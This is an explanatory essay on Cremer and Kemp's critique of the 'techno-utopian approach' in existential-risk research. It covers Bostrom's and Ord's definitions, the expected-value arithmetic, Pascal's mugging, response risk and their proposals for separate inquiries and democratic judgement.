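# The critique of the "techno-utopian approach" and the case for democratising existential-risk research

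## What existential-risk research is and how the dispute began

Existential-risk studies is a small academic field that took shape in the early 2000s around the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most of its members work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, though the meaning of "potential" is disputed.

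Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career existential-risk researchers, challenged the foundations of their field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its most influential approach, which they named the "techno-utopian approach", depends on moral views that few people hold. They wanted the field to draw on a wider range of people and methods, and to put its policy recommendations to democratic judgement.

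### From Bostrom's first paper to *The Precipice*

According to Cremer and Kemp, the field aims to identify existential and global catastrophic risks, trace their possible causes, work out what is morally at stake, and find ways of preventing or reducing the damage. "Global catastrophic risk" is the looser term. Most definitions require an enormous loss of life worldwide, such as the death of a tenth of the population, and most would include the Black Death. It isn't called an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered.

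The idea of a separate category for disasters without recovery goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which Bostrom wrote while at Yale. He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A conventional world war would not qualify, since humanity could eventually rebuild, though Bostrom added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable.

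Nick Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has taken people or their successors far beyond present human biology. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Bostrom also offered a rough ranking of the bangs by probability as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and asteroids much further down.

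Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the concept and rebuilt the categories. The measuring stick was now "technological maturity", meaning capabilities close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. The four types of existential catastrophe are:

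- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, because it collapses again and again, or because progress levels off.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events destroy them.

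Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He thought it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if people evolved or re-engineered themselves into another species, but that permanently preventing this might be one.

The 2013 paper also contains the argument that gave the field its sense of urgency. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

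Bostrom put numbers on this with an expected-value calculation. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation. If future minds could run on computers spread through space, Bostrom's estimate rose to 10⁵² lives, and far smaller reductions in risk would outweigh almost any ordinary good deed.

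From this he drew a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He acknowledged that he was assuming that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He called this a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and did not try to show that it was the right one.

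The philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, brought these ideas to a general readership in *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020). He described three ways humanity could lose its future: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with artificial intelligence as the largest contributor. Cremer and Kemp point out that the British prime minister Boris Johnson had cited Ord, and that existential risk had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General. They also found that by May 2021 Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with a rival framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the older papers did have longer to collect citations, but the gap is wide enough to show that the field was using Bostrom's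 vocabulary.

### Three definitions of existential risk

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers any risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "permanent" makes some cases hard to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, a lucky escape later would show that the loss was never permanent. If it does not count, the definition leaves out the sort of event that researchers in the field want to prevent.

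Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". As an invented example, suppose that a free future is worth 100, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that the chance of escape is 5%. On the day of the takeover, expected value falls from 100 to 5. If escape later becomes impossible, it falls from 5 to zero. Humanity has then suffered two existential catastrophes, because each event destroyed a large fraction of the remaining expected value. "Value" here means whatever people care about, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not specify what that is.

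Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential risk more plainly, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Cremer and Kemp report that by potential he means the whole set of futures open to humanity. Humanity would consider which of those futures is best in a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion held after it has reduced the worst risks.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves later examined all of these options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She suggests, but does not claim to prove, that on the best reading of "potential" Ord's approach and the expected-value approach are equivalent. She also refines the simplest option, which is to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. A definition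 limited to extinction would still exclude the permanent dictatorship and a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild.

The definitions agree in most cases, but they differ over a world in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without much further technology. Under Bostrom's classification, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, because mature technology could have supported vastly more lives that were also longer and more fulfilling. Under the other two definitions, the answer depends on what one counts as "potential" or "value". Cremer and Kemp use this example against Bostrom, and they add that Ord's more neutral wording hides moral assumptions that Bostrom makes explicit.

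Technological maturity, though, appears only in Bostrom's list of types of existential risk. His one-sentence definition uses the phrase "desirable future development" instead, so someone with a different idea of what is desirable could accept the definition and reject the list. The example also contradicts the usual claim that every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, since a peaceful plateau need not kill anyone.

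### The moral views behind the techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp trace the techno-utopian approach to three moral views. Each has defenders who do not hold the other two.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever exist. A total utilitarian would prefer a world of twenty billion people to one of ten billion whose lives go equally well, even if none of the additional people has been born. Cremer and Kemp describe the view as a demand for as many people as possible with lives worth living. This is slightly too strong, because a smaller population with much better lives can have a larger sum of well-being. Total utilitarianism makes it easy to explain why early extinction would be so bad. Greaves notes that the explanation is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an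 outcome to its effects on particular people.

Transhumanism is the view that using technology to move beyond present human biology has value. A transhumanist would welcome, for example, a treatment that let people live for several centuries with sharper minds and a greater capacity for pleasure.

Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important choices, the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. A strong longtermist would fund research that made extinction very slightly less likely, rather than malaria nets that would save a thousand children this year, if they expected the research to do more good over millions of years. This goes well beyond the ordinary concern for future generations that philosophers have discussed for decades as intergenerational justice.

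These views support one another. If the number of happy lives matters, and if technology could multiply both their number and their quality, then nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, and protecting that future takes priority over nearly everything else. Cremer and Kemp call this combination of views an "ideal type", meaning a simplified model that individual authors fit to differing degrees. Bostrom's early papers fit it closely, but Cremer and Kemp concede that not every publication in the field supports every part of it.

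### The institutions and their money

The critique came from researchers at the two best-known institutes in the field. In 2021 Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005 and where Ord was also a researcher. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had set up in 2012.

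Both had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. The movement supplied much of the field's staff and funding. Ord's giving shows how closely the two were linked. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he had pledged to live on £18,000 a year and give away the rest, and he signed over the book's advance and royalties to charities that work to protect the long-term future.

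The movement's main funder was Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). On 1 December 2021 Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's online database. They found $196 million for risks from artificial intelligence, not all of it for existential risk, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. More than $14 million had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute, Cremer's employer. Elon Musk had also given the institute money, and he sat on the advisory board of Kemp's centre.

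In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising funds. The institute was therefore already shrinking when the critique appeared, and it closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The Cambridge centre is still running, as one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It reported that by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes and had begun to direct substantial sums for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

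### The paper and the quarrel

Cremer and Kemp posted their paper, *Democratising Risk*, as a preprint on 28 December 2021. Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer 2021). She also described pressure over the paper's publication and wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The paper was formally published on 3 September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. According to the contributor notes, Kemp was by then a fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study and Cremer was a doctoral student at Oxford (Cremer and Kemp 2024).

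Both sides agree that people should study human extinction and try to prevent it; the preprint begins by calling research on global catastrophes vital. Cremer and Kemp object to tying that research to one picture of a good future. They think this distorts which risks researchers take seriously and could lead them to recommend dangerous remedies, such as worldwide surveillance. They would separate the study of what could kill people on a vast scale from the question of which futures are worth having, and they would give the public a say in which risks to run. Ord holds that other moral considerations, such as duties between generations or the virtues of a civilisation, can lead to the same concern about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept these as reasons to fear extinction but deny that they add up to strong longtermism. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the field's agenda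 would survive without the three moral views, and about who should choose when protecting the future means giving up something that people value now.

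## The critique of the techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as three claims. The first is that a civilisation with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, as utilitarians measure it, mainly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling than present ones. The second is that failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to do so, would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that people have an overwhelming moral duty to prevent such a catastrophe, by exceptional measures if necessary.

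Cremer and Kemp find much of the techno-utopian approach in the field's best-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They call the approach an "ideal type" and compare it to the concept of capitalism, which covers countries with quite different economies. They direct each criticism only at publications that rely on the relevant part of the approach. This is fair to individual authors, but it also makes the approach hard to define, because they do not say how much of it a text must share to count as an example.

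### Building a field on a rare view

Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach combines three uncommon moral views. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 23.6% identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their consequences. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some utilitarians accept the total view. For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was between 30 and 33. They add that techno-utopian futures consist of pleasurable and often virtual experiences, with no central place for purpose, virtue, love or justice.

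Neither survey measured public opinion. The 23.6% figure comes from one profession, in which no moral theory has consensus support, so it counts against relying on any single theory at least as much as against utilitarianism. The membership survey shows only who joined an association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and called for more research on public values. Their description of the whole combination as a "fringe position" was a plausible guess in 2021.

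Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to rely on a view that few people hold, though they say its rarity is no evidence for or against it. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, and every theory sometimes leads to conclusions that people find unacceptable. If a small group of like-minded people acts on a mistaken theory, everyone else suffers the consequences. They think the techno-utopian approach could, for example, recommend sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation, and that a varied group of ordinary citizens almost certainly would not.

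Some philosophers in the field have proposed ways to act under moral uncertainty. One method multiplies the value each theory assigns to an action by one's confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. Suppose someone is 1% confident in total utilitarianism and 99% confident in a view that counts only people alive today. A policy would cause 1,000 deaths now and save 10 billion future lives in expectation. Total utilitarianism adds about 100 million lives to the policy's score and the other view subtracts 990, so the method strongly favours the policy. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism tends to dominate whenever the future population is large, so the method does little to prevent reliance on that theory. They also question whether anyone can compare the theories' units of value.

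Existential-risk researchers do not govern anyone, but Cremer and Kemp argue that they seek political influence and already have some. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has passed advice from prominent existential-risk researchers to the British government. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in the sense of the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. The field meets the second condition, since its researchers work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. It is less clear whether advising a government amounts to decision-making power.

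### Five objections to the definitions

The field's main definitions of existential risk all refer to what would be lost in the future. Cremer and Kemp raise five objections, most of them to wordings that don't specify what "potential" and "value" mean.

Cremer and Kemp begin by contrasting Ord's neutral wording with his examples. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, he dwells on settling space and transforming human beings. He also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, which Cremer and Kemp take to mean a return to life without agriculture. They say he never explains why farming, cities, writing or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about equality, freedom or virtue might think they don't. Ord could answer that people without advanced technology cannot deflect an asteroid. Cremer and Kemp doubt this argument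 when he uses it against a halt to technological progress, because present technology might be enough to keep humanity safe. Their objection does not apply to a society without farming, which would lack present technology too.

The second objection is that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low, and only then to hold the Long Reflection on what humanity's potential is. But he defines an existential risk as a threat to that potential. To decide which risks to reduce, and to know when they are low enough, people would need the answer that the Long Reflection is supposed to provide. Cremer and Kemp offer a partial solution. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could destroy many good futures, whichever of them is best. The plan can therefore start with extinction and similar disasters.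 It gives much less guidance about futures that some people would welcome and others would dread.

Cremer and Kemp's third objection is that people cannot put off choosing between conflicting values, even if, as Ord might suggest, humanity tries to keep all its options open for now. Ord wants to close off some options, such as permanent dystopias, and nobody can recognise a dystopia without a view of what makes a society good. Steps towards safety also require sacrifices that people weigh differently. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone else may see faster progress as the threat. Cremer and Kemp point out that even the COVID-19 pandemic, a far smaller crisis, divided people with different ideas of a good society. This objection is stronger than the charge of circularity because it applies even to someone who wants only to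 prevent extinction. That person still has to decide how much freedom or prosperity to give up for a given reduction in risk.

Their fourth objection is that abstract language can hide values even from the researcher who uses it. Readers can see and reject Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity, but they may not notice a similar commitment in the word "potential".

Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that the definitions are too vague to support a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. The definitions do not specify how much potential humanity must lose, how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable an event must be before it counts as a risk worth taking seriously, so two researchers could apply them correctly and still classify the same danger differently.

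Definitions of existential risk remain vague. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found several definitions in use and none that everyone accepts, though they did find a "common-sense understanding" of the scale involved. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still uses Ord's wording and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, where several million deaths would be enough for a risk to count as catastrophic. Researchers can evidently work with a loose definition when they are mainly tracing how harm might occur, but the looseness matters more when they rank risks or recommend policies.

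Cremer and Kemp use artificial intelligence to illustrate how the techno-utopian approach affects policy. Although Ord ranked AI as the largest risk, he recommended research into safe forms of advanced AI and did not propose a moratorium or democratic control of its development. Yet they observe that in biology, researchers in the field are often willing to stop dangerous work. One possible explanation is that bans are more practical in biology. Another is that advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

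They also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a path that people can do little to change. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have limited further research. Existential-risk researchers dispute the accusation. The treaty does show that restraint should be considered, though one example cannot establish that states could restrain AI.

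### Hazards, vulnerability and exposure

Books on existential risk usually have a chapter for each danger, such as asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Cremer and Kemp call this approach "hazard-centric" and contrast it with the methods of climate science and disaster research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, treats risk as a combination of the event that does the damage (hazard), the extent to which people and systems are in its way (exposure), and how easily they suffer harm (vulnerability). It also counts the risks that come from people's responses.

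A medium-sized volcanic eruption would not appear on a list of hazards that could kill everyone, but it could be catastrophic if it struck infrastructure on which much of the world depended. Cremer and Kemp also give the example of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might work well for decades while greenhouse gases continued to build up. If a nuclear war or a solar flare then stopped it for a long period, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive very quickly, in a world already damaged by the first disaster. Someone who studied the spraying and the war separately could miss the combined danger.

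Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express the idea as a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

This is a reprint of the rival framework from 2018 that Cremer and Kemp found was rarely cited. Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving a society's vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard would. The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, since researchers have no agreed unit of vulnerability. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures by whether they come from human nature or humanity's position in space and time, a failure to act, misguided action, or deliberate choice.

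Critics argue that better surveillance using AI might help a government catch someone engineering a pandemic, but the same tools could help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear weapons that deter attack because they are hidden. Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical remedy, such as more vaccine production, could persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

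Liu and colleagues object to the narrow range of routes to existential catastrophe that researchers have studied, but say they do not necessarily object to Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid. A committed longtermist could accept all of this part of the critique, because it doesn't depend on any disagreement about total utilitarianism or transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp go further in one respect, since they also want researchers to study the dangers of responses to existential risk.

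Many researchers have moved in this direction. Sundaram and Mani, who work at Kemp's former centre in Cambridge, describe a third wave of research that looks for weak points in connected systems and for disasters that set off other disasters. Their description follows a history of the field published in 2020, so the change began before the critique appeared. *What could go wrong?*, an article in the newsletter Existential Crunch, reports that a 2023 UN report also defined hazards with "escalation potential" by how they combine with vulnerabilities and exposures. The criticism fits the books by Bostrom and Ord better than it fits this newer work.

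### The line between existential and other catastrophes

Bostrom's approach gives existential risks a much higher priority than other disasters. In 2002 he described the great catastrophes of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not changed humanity's long-term fate. Ord is more moderate and thinks some effort should go to "risk factors", which would not destroy humanity's potential directly but could make an existential catastrophe more likely.

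Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands human societies well enough to draw this line. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, and historians do not know whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course. Even the threshold for a global catastrophe is uncertain. Sundaram and Mani report figures ranging from 10% to 25% of the world's population killed.

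Cremer and Kemp argue that, in practice, the distinction favours speculative dangers over familiar ones. They warn that a field searching for one hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Researchers know a good deal about climate change, and some have concluded that it would not kill everyone. They know far less about advanced AI, so they cannot rule out scenarios in which it does. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

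Researchers should ask how much climate change, for example, raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by which plausible routes, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. This is a better question, but it still makes extinction the outcome that matters most and requires estimating probabilities for events that have never happened.

### Bostrom's expected-value sum

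Expected-value reasoning requires those probabilities and a figure for what is at stake. Cremer and Kemp criticise this reasoning using a calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper, but they do not mention that the calculation contains an arithmetical error.

Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives rests on at least 10⁵⁴ years of life in computer-based minds. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻²⁰. The calculation is:

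10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's paper gives the answer as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. This is too small by a factor of ten billion. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found the same discrepancy in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Cremer and Kemp also misquoted the 10⁵⁴ life-years as 10⁵⁴ people, and they kept that figure in the 2024 version. Using it would raise the correct answer from 10³⁰ to 10³².

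| Future lives at stake | Chance the estimate is right | Reduction in risk | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵² (Bostrom's figure in lives) | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 10⁵⁴ (as Cremer and Kemp quote it) | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³² |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's estimate for life on Earth) | 100% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |

Bostrom's conclusion holds despite the error, because both answers are far greater than a billion lives. But a calculation that can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing its conclusion is a poor guide to action, which supports the critics. In the last row, where humanity stays on Earth in biological form, the same reduction in risk is worth one ten-thousandth of a life. Almost all the value in this particular calculation therefore depends on digital minds and the settlement of space, the most techno-utopian of Bostrom's assumptions.

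The probabilities are no more reliable than the estimates of value. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Two were estimates of the chance that laboratory research on more dangerous influenza viruses would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also found that existential-risk researchers often repeat poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

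Cremer and Kemp conclude that expected value is unsuitable in practice for judging effects on the long-term future, and that a figure such as Ord's one in six can give the public a false impression of scientific precision. From similar evidence, Beard and colleagues conclude that researchers need numbers to set priorities and compare risks, and they recommend better ways to get them, such as structured surveys of experts. That seems right, because people who refuse to state a probability still have to decide where to spend money. But better surveys would not help much with a number like 10⁻²⁰, which no expert could estimate from experience.

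### Pascal's mugging

Very large values create another problem for expected-value reasoning, even when the arithmetic is correct. Bostrom (2009) described it himself in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, the mugger promises to use magical powers to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days of happy life.

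Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger can and will keep his promise of 10¹⁸ happy days. The promise therefore has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over. However sceptical he had been, the mugger could have promised enough happy days to outweigh his doubt.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaced the magic with figures from existential-risk research. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will wipe out humanity. The only laboratory that could make a vaccine in time belongs to a brewery, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. The descendant thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plot is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that buying the stranger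 a pint will make the difference. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, so the pint is worth ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that humanity would probably die out early from some other cause. Even if he puts the chance of that at 99%, the pint is worth a tenth of a life. The stranger then points out that any action might affect human survival. Driving to one shop instead of another could make him collide with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal suggests that equally far-fetched stories about the other shop would cancel this out, but he has no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. With so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference would determine which shop he should choose.

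Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide what to do. Cremer and Kemp report that several researchers in the field avoid the problem by saying that advanced AI is dangerous enough, and likely enough to arrive this century, to justify action without such extreme calculations. Cremer and Kemp reply that this argument covers only AI and gives no guidance on remote or speculative risks. They acknowledge that some philosophers defend fanaticism, but until the theory is settled, they would ignore dangers that fail a basic test of plausibility.

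The researchers' answer is stronger than they acknowledge. A one-in-six chance of catastrophe within a century would be serious on almost any moral view, and the Pascal's mugging objection would not apply. But anyone who takes this position has to defend the one-in-six estimate, and can't fall back on 10⁵² future lives if it turns out to be much too high.

### Response risk

Measures against a danger can do harm of their own, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. Their main concern is emergency powers, which let a government set aside ordinary laws and oversight to protect the state. A greater threat can justify greater powers, and no threat is greater than extinction. Governments may keep these powers after the emergency has passed. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp trace much of the country's later surveillance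 network to it. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack had already led the country to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Kemp calls this tendency to reassert control the "Stomp Reflex". He and Cremer also cite a study by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments may use more of these powers when a disaster is already going badly in ways the study did not measure.

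Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially easy to misuse, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside a future of astronomical value. They point to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom considered how to survive a technology that destroys civilisation by default. The measures he considered included worldwide real-time surveillance, with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Bostrom's defenders say he was exploring a hypothetical case, while Cremer and Kemp note that he published the paper in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. They accept that most techno-utopians do not want to justify anything abhorrent, but they fear that an aspiring autocrat could use the argument. They also worry that the military establishments, technology firms and powerful states that would run the surveillance are the main creators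 of the dangers. A permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so even someone who accepts the whole techno-utopian approach has to count the risk of one against any policy that concentrates power.

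## The proposed alternative: separate questions and democratic judgement

Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the study of existential risk into four inquiries, rather than offering a new definition to replace Bostrom's or Ord's. This would let scientists estimate the chance of a disaster without first agreeing on which future is best. Ordinary citizens would then judge the policies that researchers recommend.

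### Four inquiries

The table applies Cremer and Kemp's four inquiries to nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

| Inquiry | What it studies | A question about nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | The causes and probability of global catastrophes | How likely is a war that burns enough cities, and how many people would starve? |
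| Extinction risks | Whatever adds to the probability of human extinction, including global catastrophes | Could the survivors die out later, and how? |
| Extinction ethics | Whether and why human extinction would be bad | Why would it be worse if nobody survived than if a few people did? |
| Existential ethics | How good or bad different forms of society would be, today and in the deep future | If the survivors never rebuilt an industrial society, would humanity have lost its potential? |

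Two climate modellers who disagree about total utilitarianism can still agree on how much a given amount of smoke would reduce the harvest. Their estimate would also help researchers who study extinction, because a hungry and scattered population might not survive a later pandemic.

Philosophers who agree that extinction would be bad disagree about why. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. On her view, the last step in Parfit's comparison, from 99% dead to everyone dead, might make things only slightly worse. People who disagree about this would still want to know how likely each outcome was.

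Existential ethics is harder because it requires a view about which societies are worth having. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers start by listing dystopias that most moral theories would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on what humanity's potential is. They also want researchers to say which dangers matter under almost any set of values and which matter only to people with a particular idea of that potential.

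Separate inquiries would prevent some confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. Ord would instead have given one figure for extinction and explained the values behind including the other two outcomes.

But the scheme has no obvious place for estimating the chance of a permanent dictatorship. A regime that killed few people would be neither a global catastrophe nor a cause of extinction, and existential ethics would cover only how bad it was. Someone would still have to forecast it, after making a moral judgement about what to count. In the summary they added to the 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp make this less clear by recommending that the study of "existential and global catastrophic risk" be separated from both kinds of ethics, although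 in their own scheme existential ethics provides the grounds for defining an existential risk.

"Democratising Risk" accepts that the inquiries overlap and that values always enter into risk analysis to some extent. It claims only that separating the questions would make the analysis more objective and its assumptions easier to see. A longtermist could agree to this without giving anything up, since they could still combine the answers afterwards.

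### What they mean by democracy

Cremer and Kemp use Landemore's definition of democracy, in which many people who think in different ways have equal power over a decision, discuss it, and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote. An opinion poll does not meet this definition because the respondents do not deliberate, and a public consultation does not meet it because officials can ignore the results. A committee of similar experts may deliberate and vote, but it lacks the cognitive diversity that the definition requires.

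Democracy in this sense is a matter of degree, so Cremer and Kemp support surveys as well as citizens' assemblies. In a citizens' assembly, a group of people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and make recommendations. An assembly cannot give every citizen equal power over its decision, but a fair lottery gives everyone an equal chance of taking part.

In the forum debate about Cremer and Kemp's paper, one reader asked whether they would replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with a representative group of citizens who knew nothing about climate science. The same reader thought their argument implied that philanthropists should hand their money to elected governments. Cremer rejected both suggestions, replying that the paper had never proposed replacing experts and that democratic procedures include much more than occasional elections.

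### Research, policy and money

"Democratising" existential-risk research could mean changing who does the research, who judges its policy recommendations or who allocates its funds. The paper proposes the first two changes, and only the forum post proposes the third.

Cremer and Kemp want research institutions to be less hierarchical, to have fewer conflicts of interest, and to include people with more varied disciplines, backgrounds and values. They say analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field. These reforms would make the field more diverse but not democratic in Landemore's sense, because citizens would have no vote on its findings. One forum reader could not see what the two sides disagreed about here. Almost all researchers would welcome colleagues from other disciplines, the reader wrote, and Cremer and Kemp presumably did not want randomly chosen juries to do the research.

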